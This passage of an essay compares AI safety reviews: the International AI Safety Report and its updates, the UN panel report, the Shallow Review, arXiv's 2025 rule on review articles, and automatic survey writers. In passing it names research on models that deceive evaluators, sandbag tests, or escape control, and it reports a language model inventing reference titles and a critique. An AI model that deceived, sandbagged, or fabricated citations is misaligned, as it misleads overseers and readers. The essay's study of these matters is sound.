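A control engineer or statistician who starts from *AI Safety for Everyone* will find familiar problems, methods with published tests, and journals where they could publish. They will also learn that their training is useful, which they might not learn from the forums. But they will learn little about models that deceive their evaluators or behave differently when they detect a test, and could easily conclude that hardly anyone studies this behavior.

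A philosopher or economist who starts from a corpus like Kirchner and colleagues' will soon find those worries, the arguments behind them, and people willing to discuss half-finished ideas. They will have to judge quality without peer review. They may also think a problem is new when engineers have worked on it for decades under another name, and they will see less of the research on discrimination and other present harms.

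The choice may also affect whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. Those papers would be a good next step for someone who has read only one group's work.

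## The International AI Safety Report, with new editions and updates in between

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report and expect new editions, whereas nobody was obliged to revise the reviews discussed so far. In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work since.

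Bengio's team presented an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. No further edition or Key Update seems to have appeared in the ten months since, a longer gap than the one between the first edition and the first Key Update. An Australian government page on the report, updated in June 2026, still describes the February edition.

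### Who writes it and who decides

The second edition names 33 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to 24 senior advisers, nearly 50 companies and civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers incorporate these comments "where appropriate". The panel gives only technical feedback, and the independent writers jointly have full discretion over the content.

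This arrangement probably helped the report continue after the panel's membership changed, because a missing or unwilling member could have delayed publication if the panel's approval had been required. In 2025 the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 list has the other 29 countries but not the United States. Its absence is awkward for an assessment meant to be shared internationally, since American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models counted for 2025 in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body.

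American companies still take part as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on both editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. They know things about their own models that few outsiders know, but they also have an interest in how the report describes those models. The acknowledgements list the reviewers but don't show who asked for which change.

### Notes, updates and editions

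The first edition was out of date before it appeared, as Bengio acknowledged in a note about OpenAI's o3 model. The note included a graph of the new test scores and mentioned R1, a cheaper reasoning model that DeepSeek released in the same month as the report. Footnotes under the key findings and at the start of several sections referred readers to the note. Instead of reworking the risk assessments, Bengio asked readers to adjust them. This was quick and honest, but it left the hardest part of the update to people who had come to the report for help.

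The report added Key Updates between its yearly editions because AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", as Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) added that they thought people got used to new abilities so quickly that it was hard to judge how fast AI was improving. In January, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain, but by October millions of people used them daily without finding them remarkable. A dated series helps because readers can look up what seemed impressive nine months earlier.

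The first update covered capabilities and the risks that follow from them. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards. It included the 2025 findings on data poisoning and emergent misalignment that readers of "Foundational Challenges" would have needed.

The Key Updates are separate documents, whereas living reviews in medicine revise the same text as new trials arrive. Someone who downloads only the January 2025 edition will therefore miss later results. An update also doesn't revisit claims outside its topic. In Fok and colleagues' terms, the Key Updates are mostly empirical, while structural and interpretive changes come only with a new edition.

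### One claim in four documents

The report's statements about mathematics show how well this worked. Both full editions list what "most experts agree" AI can and can't do. The table below gives the wording on mathematics and how many months after publication it stopped fairly describing the limit of AI's ability.

| Document | Wording on mathematics | What overtook it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
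| First edition, January 2025 | AI can solve "textbook mathematics and science problems at up to a graduate level" | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 6 |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | The best models solve Olympiad questions "at the gold medal level" | Solution of a longstanding open problem, July 2026 | 9 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | A reference back to "AI progress on mathematical reasoning" | No new claim to overtake | – |
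| Second edition, February 2026 | AI can't solve problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" | Solution of a longstanding open problem, July 2026 | 5 |

In July 2026, *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, listed the solution of a longstanding open mathematical problem among recent developments in AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By then, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen to 88% from 19% in January 2025.

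The February wording ruled out both "novel insight" and "heavy compositional reasoning". "Novel insight" is vague, so someone could still defend that part by arguing that a solution only combined known methods in a new way. But that defense would not work for the other part, because combining many known steps is roughly what "heavy compositional reasoning" means.

The 2025 wordings remained true but came to understate what AI could do, since a model that can prove new theorems can also solve textbook problems. The February 2026 statement was about what AI could not do, and it became false. Newcomers should therefore check a review's "cannot" statements first, even where it reports agreement among experts, because the experts could only agree about the systems they had seen. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so that evidence was already at least two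 months old when the statement appeared.

Some of the report's other statements about capabilities will stay true for much longer because they rule out so little. Bengio wrote in the first edition that progress could be anything "from slow to extremely rapid", which was a fair summary of expert opinion.

### Why two figures for the same ability differed

The report's figures for the length of tasks AI can complete are harder to compare across documents. In October 2025, the First Key Update stated that leading systems could handle some software tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. In February 2026, the second edition's list of key developments gave about half an hour, up from under ten minutes, so a reader comparing the two documents might think AI had got worse.

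The two figures differ because they assume different success rates. The October figure was for tasks that systems completed half of the time. Later in the second edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that the best systems could still complete tasks of just over two hours at that rate, but only tasks of about 25 minutes at a success rate of 80%. Both figures were right, but the only hint that the standard had changed was the word "reliably" in the February summary.

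Such figures go out of date at a fairly predictable rate. If the length of task doubles every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of

2^(t/d).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found a doubling time of four to seven months. At that rate, a figure printed in an annual edition would be too low by a factor of between 3.3 and 8 just before the next edition came out. Key Updates every six months would reduce this to between 1.8 and 2.8, so the latest printed figure would still sometimes be less than half the true one. This calculation assumes that the trend continues and ignores the delay before publication.

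Forecasts that depend on the same trend can go out of date too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, at the current rate, AI would by 2030 be able to complete well-defined software tasks requiring several days' work. Five months later, the UN panel wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, a forecast that has turned out to be more accurate.

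### What a government mandate includes

The report is written for policymakers, which affects its contents in ways a researcher may not expect. The writers make no policy recommendations, and in the first edition they also chose not to discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of AI development. A newcomer can learn from the report what a safeguard does and how often it fails, but not whether a government should require it. The first edition also left out most of AI's benefits, though the writers acknowledged that policymakers have to weigh them against the risks.

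The second edition's narrower scope also removed the sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't from the contents list, along with the bias, environmental, privacy and copyright topics mentioned earlier. The 2025 edition had six headings for *systemic risks*, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a single model. The second edition keeps only the one on jobs and adds one on people's ability to make their own choices.

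Bengio and colleagues justify the new focus partly by citing the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. But the declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, so it could have supported either edition's focus. The team itself chose the new focus, after what Bengio describes as extensive consultation.

The headings of the 2026 report may not match what its chair, Yoshua Bengio, considers neglected. In an interview about this second edition, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he worried that people paid too little attention to how AI could help companies preserve monopolies or politicians hold on to power, a concern missing from the headings.

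### How the report shows disagreement

The report mostly presents experts' disagreements as a range of opinions, without names or numbers. The 2025 executive summary, for example, states that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. This range is more useful than a compromise that nobody believes, but readers can't tell how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds.

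For the second edition, the team tried to make the uncertainty more specific. It used four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. The team also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities. Readers can later compare a forecast with what happened, which they can't do with a statement that experts disagree.

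The most direct published criticism of the report is in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which responded to the first edition from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering tradition that studies accidents as failures of whole systems, including the people and organisations in them. Dobbe found much of the report informative but objected that it dealt primarily with technical ways to reduce risk. He also stressed that reliability is not the same as safety. A component can work exactly as designed and still contribute to an accident, for instance because nobody trained the staff who depend on it.

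The criticism fits the first edition well, since its chapter on the subject was called "Technical approaches to risk management". Nobody on the team seems to have published a reply. In the second edition, the chapter is called "Risk management", and it includes institutional problems and a section on how society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Dobbe is among that edition's roughly 70 informal reviewers. This doesn't prove that his criticism caused the changes, but the team was able to invite a critic to review the next edition, a chance that one-off surveys rarely offer.

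Bengio and colleagues also write that no one maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated account of what AI can do, and that existing reviews, including their own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

### The United Nations panel's broader report

The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers some of the topics missing from the second edition. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members serve three-year terms (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*) and act in a personal capacity. They cover seven areas, including health, education, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and discuss benefits as well as risks.

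The preliminary report covers its broad range of subjects in about 60 pages, including references, compared with roughly 220 for the second edition of the safety report, so each subject gets much less space. It suits newcomers who want to see where safety research fits among other concerns about AI. The safety report is a better starting point for someone who needs to know how well a particular safeguard works.

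The panel handles one disagreement about AI's effect on jobs particularly well. In the United States, researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel gives both results and suggests an explanation that readers could test: the same technology may have different effects under different institutions.

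The preliminary report's disclaimer describes "a broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point, which is also true of the safety report. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because at least four members of the UN panel besides Bengio had worked on the safety report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee.

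The UN panel's members also promise to publish short briefs on fast-moving topics between its annual reports. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If the briefs arrive on time, they could serve some of the same purposes as the 2025 Key Updates.

### What it costs, and what a subfield could copy

Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, and the team published it in February 2026. In the meantime, the team also produced the two Key Updates, with 18 named writers for the first and 13 for the second. Most of these writers also worked on the new edition, so some of their reading for the updates presumably served both purposes.

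The second edition lists a secretariat of 14 people who kept the process moving, nine at the UK government's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The total hours are harder to estimate, but if each of the 33 writers spent only four weeks on the text, drafting alone would have taken more than two and a half years of one person's working time. That excludes the time of the secretariat, the advisers and everyone who commented on drafts.

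A research subfield could find enough writers. *Open Problems*, by Sharkey and colleagues, had 29 authors, and the survey by Barez and colleagues had 27, close to the size of the safety report's writing team. These writers already knew the literature, but they lacked an organisation with a reason to bring them together again the next year.

The safety report doesn't depend on the same people returning. Only 13 of the second edition's 33 writers had written for the first, and the two people who had led the earlier writing became advisers for the planning phase. By contrast, when Bereska and Gavves turned to other work, their review had no one else to maintain it. A subfield that wanted a lasting series would need a journal, institute or non-profit to own the title and appoint new editors.

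It would also need deadlines. Diplomatic summits set them for the safety report, and a large annual conference could do the same for a field like mechanistic interpretability. An advisory panel of government nominees would be much less useful there, because hardly any governments have positions on technical topics such as sparse autoencoders. A few reviewers from rival research groups would probably catch more mistakes.

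Several parts of the Report's model cost very little. Any group of authors can state the date of their newest evidence, add a note at the front when an important result arrives late, and begin a new edition with a list of what has changed. A few of them could write a ten-page update on one topic halfway through the year. The main expense is a coordinator to chase contributors, check citations and start again after publication. Schmidt Sciences paid for *Open Problems* once, but a series would need a funder to pay the coordinator's salary every year.

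## The Shallow Review, a map of the field redrawn every year

The Shallow Review began as a LessWrong post, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which two people published in November 2023 under the names technicalities and Stag. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it has no government mandate. Technicalities, who appears in the text as Gavin, complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to guide anyone. Researchers had no shared knowledge of which projects others had abandoned or renamed, so nobody could tell whether money and people were going to the right places.

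The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, had five authors and came out on 29 December 2024. The research firm Arb Research published the third in mid-December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but judging by the last two release dates, it would not be due for another week or more.

Each edition organises the field by *research agenda*, a line of work that may include many papers and several organisations. Arb Research admits this is a messy unit. Some agendas are united by a method, others by an aim, and a few mainly by a leader and that leader's collaborators.

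### Making the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It added every post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI, a year of Twitter and several conference pages. This produced more than 2,000 links, and the review included about 700 of them. Elsewhere the edition gives figures of 3,300 candidate links and about 800 in the finished review, probably because the authors counted at different stages and added many links by hand.

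A language model filtered the links for relevance and provisionally assigned them to agendas. The authors found that it systematically left things out, so they set the filter to keep doubtful links and then reviewed the remaining links themselves. Their review would catch papers in the wrong category, but not papers the filter had already removed. They also asked a model to build the categories from the papers, and judged the results not very good.

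The Shallow Review arranges research agendas as a tree, but a person or paper can appear on several branches. Each entry took about two hours, twice as long as in 2024. Ten of the authors' friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the authors asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Anyone can download the data and code. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

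Two hours for each of 74 agendas comes to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks for one person. Collecting links, arguing about categories and editing would add a good deal, but the total would still be far less than the International AI Safety Report needs.

### What an entry contains

An entry is closer to a directory listing than to a section of a survey. The table below condenses the wording of a short entry from the 2024 edition, on *causal abstraction*, but includes all its fields. Research in this area matches the steps of an algorithm to parts of a network to test whether the network carries out that algorithm.

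| Field | Causal abstractions, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Summary | Use causality and abstraction as foundations for interpretable AI |
| Theory of change | Decide what makes an explanation of a network correct, then find such an explanation |
| Problems it could help with | Human values are hard to specify; a superintelligence could fool its supervisors |
| Target case | Pessimistic |
| Broad approach | Cognitive |
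| Some names | Atticus Geiger |
| Estimated full-time staff | 1–10 |
| Some outputs | *Causal Abstraction*; *pyvene*; *ReFT*; a study of factual knowledge in GPT-2 Small; a defence of subspace interchange |
| Critiques | None found |
| Funder | Open Philanthropy |
| Announced funding, 2023–24 | $737,000 |

The *theory of change* is how the work is supposed to make AI safer. Many papers leave this out, so it may be the most useful line for an outsider. The target case is how hard the authors think alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, and "pessimistic" is the middle of three settings. A "cognitive" approach studies the algorithms inside a model rather than its behaviour.

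A newcomer choosing a project can use the names and outputs to find people to write to and papers to read. The staff estimates are good only for telling a crowded area from an empty one. The Shallow Review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, gives a staff estimate of 2 to 20. "None found" under critiques is weak evidence that an agenda has no critics, because Arb Research admits that its coverage of criticism is probably "severely lacking".

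The same agenda appears in all three editions, which shows how the entries have developed. The 2023 edition listed its staff and funding as unknown. The 2025 edition explains the method more clearly but no longer adds up public funding.

At the end, each edition lists inactive agendas in a "graveyard", and the two later editions also list agendas that had no public output that year. Someone writing a journal survey has little reason to report that a line of work has stopped, so a student could easily spend weeks on an agenda that its founders have left.

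### Counting the turnover

The Shallow Review redraws its list each year, so it is the best available record of how fast the field's categories change. The count below compares the agenda headings of the three editions, leaving out entries for whole organisations (6 in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 7 in 2025).

Two entries match if they describe substantially the same aim or method, even under different names. A match is "kept" if a distinctive part of the name survived and "renamed" otherwise. An agenda is "split" if several entries replaced it, "merged" if it now shares an entry with another old agenda, and "dropped" if no entry clearly continues it. "Added" entries have no match in the previous edition.

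| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas in the earlier edition | 50 | 46 |
| Kept | 28 | 13 |
| Renamed | 4 | 10 |
| Split | 1 (into 2) | 2 (into 13) |
| Merged | 6 (into 3) | 11 (into 5) |
| Dropped | 11 | 10 |
| Added | 9 | 33 |
| Agendas in the later edition | 46 | 74 |

The Shallow Review dropped about 22% of its agendas in both years, but the share that kept their names fell from 56% to 28%. A newcomer who searched the 2025 edition for headings from 2024 would not have found most of them, although nearly four-fifths of the agendas were still there in some form.

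Of the 50 agendas in the 2023 edition, 31 can be traced through 2024 to an entry in 2025. If that rate of loss continued, the number left after t years would be

50 × (31/50)^(t/2),

so half would be gone after about three years, and about 15 would remain in 2028. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the field's active agendas had changed completely over the previous five years, and guessed that a couple would survive the next five. On these figures that was too gloomy, though two intervals are a thin basis for a forecast.

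Only eight agendas kept recognisably the same name throughout without merging or splitting. Four of them are small theoretical programmes: the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, mild optimisation and behaviour alignment theory. The 2023 edition estimated that two or three people worked full time on each. An agenda that depends on a few people with a fixed idea of their work may keep its name more easily than one with hundreds of people.

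Some of the matches are debatable. Arb Research calls its section on the geometry of representations new, but the count treats it as the successor to a 2024 entry for Simplex, a team that looked for similar structure inside models. Several entries could also move between "renamed", "merged" and "dropped", so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

### How much of the change is in the field

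The categories changed partly because the reviewers changed their minds about how to divide the field. Arb Research writes that its 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based and more about solution type", and many headings that used to be team names are now topics. In the two earlier editions, the first two categories were understanding models and controlling them. In 2025 the main division was between *black-box* work, on a model's behaviour, and *white-box* work, on its internals.

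The Shallow Review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links only to about 360. Most of the other 440 probably came from more thorough searching, as the Shallow Review partly acknowledges.

A new heading often covers older research. *Unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was only a cross-reference in 2024 but had its own entry with 18 outputs in 2025. A year earlier, latent adversarial training had gone from a remark under another heading to its own entry, which it later lost.

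Other changes do reflect what researchers were doing. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described only in February 2025, had 17 outputs by the end of November. The single broad entry on evaluating models in 2024 became 11 in 2025. The 2024 entry had already covered several of these topics, such as situational awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but by 2025 there was enough work on each to justify a separate list. Evaluations as a whole, including attempts to break models, made up nearly a quarter of the outputs listed under agendas.

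Research agendas that the review lists as dead or without public output can become active again. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 edition, listed debate among the dead ideas because its supporters had moved on to other names. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge a question too hard to settle alone. The 2025 edition listed debate again under its old name, with six outputs. Anthropic's plan to supervise models by reading their written reasoning had no public output in 2024, according to that year's edition. A year later, *chain of thought monitoring*, which rests on the same idea, had 17 outputs.

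Other researchers divide the field differently. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts training on human ratings, inferring goals from behaviour and training on written principles under one heading, value learning and specification. The Shallow Review spreads these over at least three entries. Its turnover from year to year therefore reflects how one group of authors sees the field, but largely the same people worked on each edition, which makes the editions easier to compare.

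### What the map leaves out

The authors call their review "shallow" and write that they are specialists in almost none of the areas it covers. They use only public information, so they miss an unknown amount of work at companies. They tried to include early and hard-to-explain ideas but mostly failed, and ended up with work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. This seriously limits the review's usefulness to someone hoping to find a neglected question.

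The scope is also narrower than the title suggests. The 2025 edition excludes misuse, policy, security, AI rights and resilience, among other subjects, so people with skills in law or economics will find few agendas in it to join.

The labels also reflect a point of view. The Shallow Review matches each agenda with problems from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) explains that these are core problems only in one view of the field. It connects 24 agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values and six with the difficulty of building systems that accept correction. Someone who doubts that a future AI would resist being switched off might not see the second as a problem.

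The authors have been fairly open about their connections. In the 2023 edition, Gavin disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups and had received a burrito from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Coefficient Giving's support raises a larger question, because it also funds many of the listed agendas. Nothing in the entries suggests that it influenced them, but a funder has an obvious use for a survey of the work it funds.

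One reader thought the second edition should not exist because its length would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The authors disagreed, but they printed the objection near the top and warned readers not to mistake activity for progress. A newcomer can use the long list of outputs to see where people are working, but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the work succeeded.

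### Titles that nobody wrote

After the 2025 edition appeared, a reader pointed out a more basic problem in the entry "Neglected Approaches", which covers work by the company AE Studio on promising ideas that others have overlooked. The reader, who had taken part in that work, commented that a language model seemed to have made up the titles of all three listed outputs. The links did lead to real work. The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which did not seem to exist, and whose link was a placeholder containing the words "example-critique".

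The invented critique was the worse mistake, because a newcomer who only skimmed the entry would have believed that somebody had published an objection. Anyone who followed the links to the outputs would still have reached the right pages.

Another reader asked how much the authors had used AI to write the post. The authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves, and pointed to their account of how they had used language models. According to Arb Research, the models extracted details such as titles from web pages, sorted links and helped with the final formatting. The authors gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

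A model that extracts or formats titles can make one up even if people wrote all the prose, and this is the most likely explanation here. The authors' assurance about the writing therefore does not cover the references, where machine-written surveys are known to contain errors. Sixty invited reviewers did not prevent the error, perhaps because experts asked for a quick look tend to check whether their own work is included and fairly described.

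The reader did not know how many other entries had the same fault, and nobody seems to have published a check of the rest. The authors had promised to edit in corrections, but this one appears in neither the edition's list of changes nor its methods section. Until someone compares all 800 links with their titles, it is safer to open a paper before citing it from the Shallow Review.

### From yearly to real-time

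The series has relied mainly on comments to correct its errors. In 2023 Gavin warned that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to point them out. After the second edition came out, a researcher commented that his agenda on human social instincts, listed the year before, was missing, and the authors restored it. Another supplied his group's new name, a better estimate of its staff and two missing posts.

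Some requests called for more judgement. A contributor to *guaranteed safe AI*, which aims for mathematical assurances about what a system will do, asked the authors to delete a critique as too vague. They kept it because the request came from someone involved in the project, but added the contributor's objection in a footnote, which let readers weigh both.

This system works best for people who read the forum and find their own names. It does little to help an academic who has never heard of the list, or to fix an error in an entry that nobody feels responsible for. A reader of the 2024 edition suggested making it a "living document" in a public repository, where researchers could propose changes to their own entries. The 2025 edition came with a public repository and a website for browsing the data.

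When a reader offered to help with future versions, one of the authors replied that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual" and would talk once they had recovered. Nearly a year later, no real-time version seems to have appeared. The authors expect the field to eventually outgrow a handmade list, even with help from language models. Continuous updating would spread out the reading, but somebody would still have to decide each month whether a new paper belonged under an old heading or needed a new one.

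## arXiv's 2025 rule on review articles and the spread of machine-written surveys

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has required computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted (*Attention Authors*, 2025). According to the news site The Decoder, arXiv will probably reject a submission that arrives without proof of this. An open-problems paper is part review and part position paper, so it could fall under the rule on either ground. The Shallow Review appears on its own website and a forum instead, so each edition can be published as soon as it is finished.

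### arXiv's reasons

arXiv blamed the volume of submissions. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* (2025) quotes its explanation that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that the increase was sharpest in computer science. Many of the reviews amounted to little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv's moderators are volunteers who decide whether a paper belongs on the server, and they don't referee it, so arXiv now leaves the judgement of quality to journals and conferences.

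arXiv also maintained that this was not technically a new rule, since reviews had never been an official content type and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Its own list, *Policies for specific content types*, partly bears this out. In January 2026 it named review articles neither among the types arXiv usually accepts nor among those it usually refuses, though it did allow books and book chapters containing "current reviews". Whatever its formal status, the change was large in practice. Bereska and Gavves, Anwar and colleagues, and Sharkey and colleagues had all posted their reviews before a journal published them.

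Research papers on how technology affects society are exempt only because they are research papers, so a review of that research would presumably still need a journal's acceptance. Authors can appeal a rejection, but arXiv sometimes requires acceptance by a journal, which a rejected review lacks, before it will consider the appeal. The decision on an appeal is final.

### Penalties and limits added in 2026

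The rule on reviews seems to have stayed the same since, but arXiv has tightened other rules. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field since 21 January 2026. Before that, an email address at a reputable institution was enough.

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. 404 Media quotes his examples of "incontrovertible evidence", which include references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept each of the author's papers before arXiv will. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal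 arXiv page, so many authors may not have seen it.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three papers. Sigurðsson also said that arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. In a review with 29 authors, one contributor's invented reference could presumably put the other 28 at risk.

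Then, on 1 October, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called this a stopgap while arXiv works out how to respond to increasingly capable AI tools. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every kind of paper in every subject, so they can't show whether the rule on reviews has reduced the number of reviews.

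### How good is the evidence of a flood?

In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that surveys had become a nuisance. A DDoS attack disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle, and they argue that a mass of near-identical surveys does the same to researchers' attention. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy". That count includes surveys written by people as well as those generated by AI. The number posted grew every year, and faster from about the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

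Lin and colleagues estimated how much of the writing was AI's by running the papers through a program that scores how likely text is to be machine-written. The average score rose after 2022. Scores from two other detectors also rose from 2022 to 2023, by 31% on one and 71% on the other. Lin and colleagues also counted authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators, and found more each year.

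The surveys had also become more alike. Surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, appeared in about one month of 2025.

The evidence that the number of surveys grew is convincing, but the evidence on who wrote them is weaker. Detectors can't reliably tell machine-written surveys from those that people wrote and a machine polished. Lin and colleagues compared references in only a few surveys for each year, and people writing independently about a young subject would also cite the same few papers. They also didn't compare surveys with ordinary research papers, so their data can't show that surveys needed their own rule.

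Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, made that comparison, noting that arXiv had published no figures to support its decision. Two detection methods found a higher share of machine-written text in reviews than in other papers, which supports arXiv's reasoning. But because reviews are a small part of what people post, the estimated number of machine-written papers was almost six times higher among non-reviews. If k is that ratio, reviews make up

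1/(1 + k)

of all machine-written papers, or about one in seven when k is 6. A rule that kept out every one of them would have left the other six.

The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Antoniak estimates that Computers & Society, arXiv's category for the social side of computing, could lose half its papers. A lawyer or political scientist entering AI safety might well look there first.

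Lin and colleagues wanted authors to disclose their use of AI and referees to apply higher standards to surveys, but they did not ask for a ban. They also proposed a more experimental idea, that researchers replace one-off surveys with jointly edited "dynamic live surveys". Someone would start a live survey by setting its scope, main questions and founding papers. An AI agent would then watch for new papers and benchmark results, and add summaries within hours. Specialists would correct the categories, settle conflicting interpretations and write the critical comparisons. As in software development, contributors could try out a different classification on a separate branch and merge it after a review and a vote. Snapshots every three or six months would give people a fixed version to cite.

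The division of labour is sensible, because the machine would do the tiring reading and people would still make the judgements. But Lin and colleagues did not build a prototype. Their incentives for contributors, such as digital badges and co-authorship of snapshots, seem weak compared with what an academic gets for a new paper.

### How an automatic survey writer works

Writing a survey used to take weeks or months. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces one in just under two hours. A user supplies a topic and a one-sentence description. One AI agent then handles the papers, another the outline and a third the text, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

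The papers agent starts with searches of a database of 294,000 AI papers, and a cheaper language model decides which of the results are relevant. Having the model judge every candidate would cost too much, so it labels about 500 and the system trains a simple classifier on those labels to rank the rest. The model then works down the ranking in batches of 100 and stops when two batches in a row contain fewer than 4% relevant papers. On average it judged 5,392 papers for each survey and kept 1,187. The agent also adds influential background papers that the relevant ones cite. If there are n relevant papers, the limit on background papers is

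B = 16√n,

rounded up. A topic with 400 relevant papers can have 320 background papers, and one with 1,600 can have 640, so a field four times as large gets only twice as much background.

Next, the outline agent groups the papers' concepts into at most 200 clusters. It reads one report on how websites describe the field and another on how earlier surveys describe it, then sketches three outlines that each organise the field differently, for example by method or by generations of technique. The agent compares the outlines, chooses one and adds useful parts of the others. A machine-written survey therefore also has a framing, much of it taken from earlier surveys.

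The text agent first writes a short trial draft to find sections that would overlap. Separate copies of the model then write the full sections in order, leaving the introduction and conclusion for last. The papers agent checks claims against the full text of the cited papers, while the outline agent checks that each section serves its purpose. Either can send work back for up to three rounds of review, even if this requires changing the outline or finding more papers. When Zhang and colleagues removed these exchanges between agents, the score for reliable evidence fell from 97.8 to 91.0 out of 100.

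A finished survey has about 18,000 words and 157 references and costs about $28. Producing one takes roughly as long as the Shallow Review spends on a single entry.

The software also rejects any reference that isn't in the database. This should prevent invented papers like the critique in the Shallow Review, though a real paper may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. arXiv's penalty for hallucinated references will therefore mostly catch careless authors, since someone using a system like SurveyWeave could post a survey that has no substance but cites only real papers. Sigurðsson acknowledged part of this problem when he told CERN Courier that tools for catching AI text have a short useful life.

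### What SurveyWeave's scores measure

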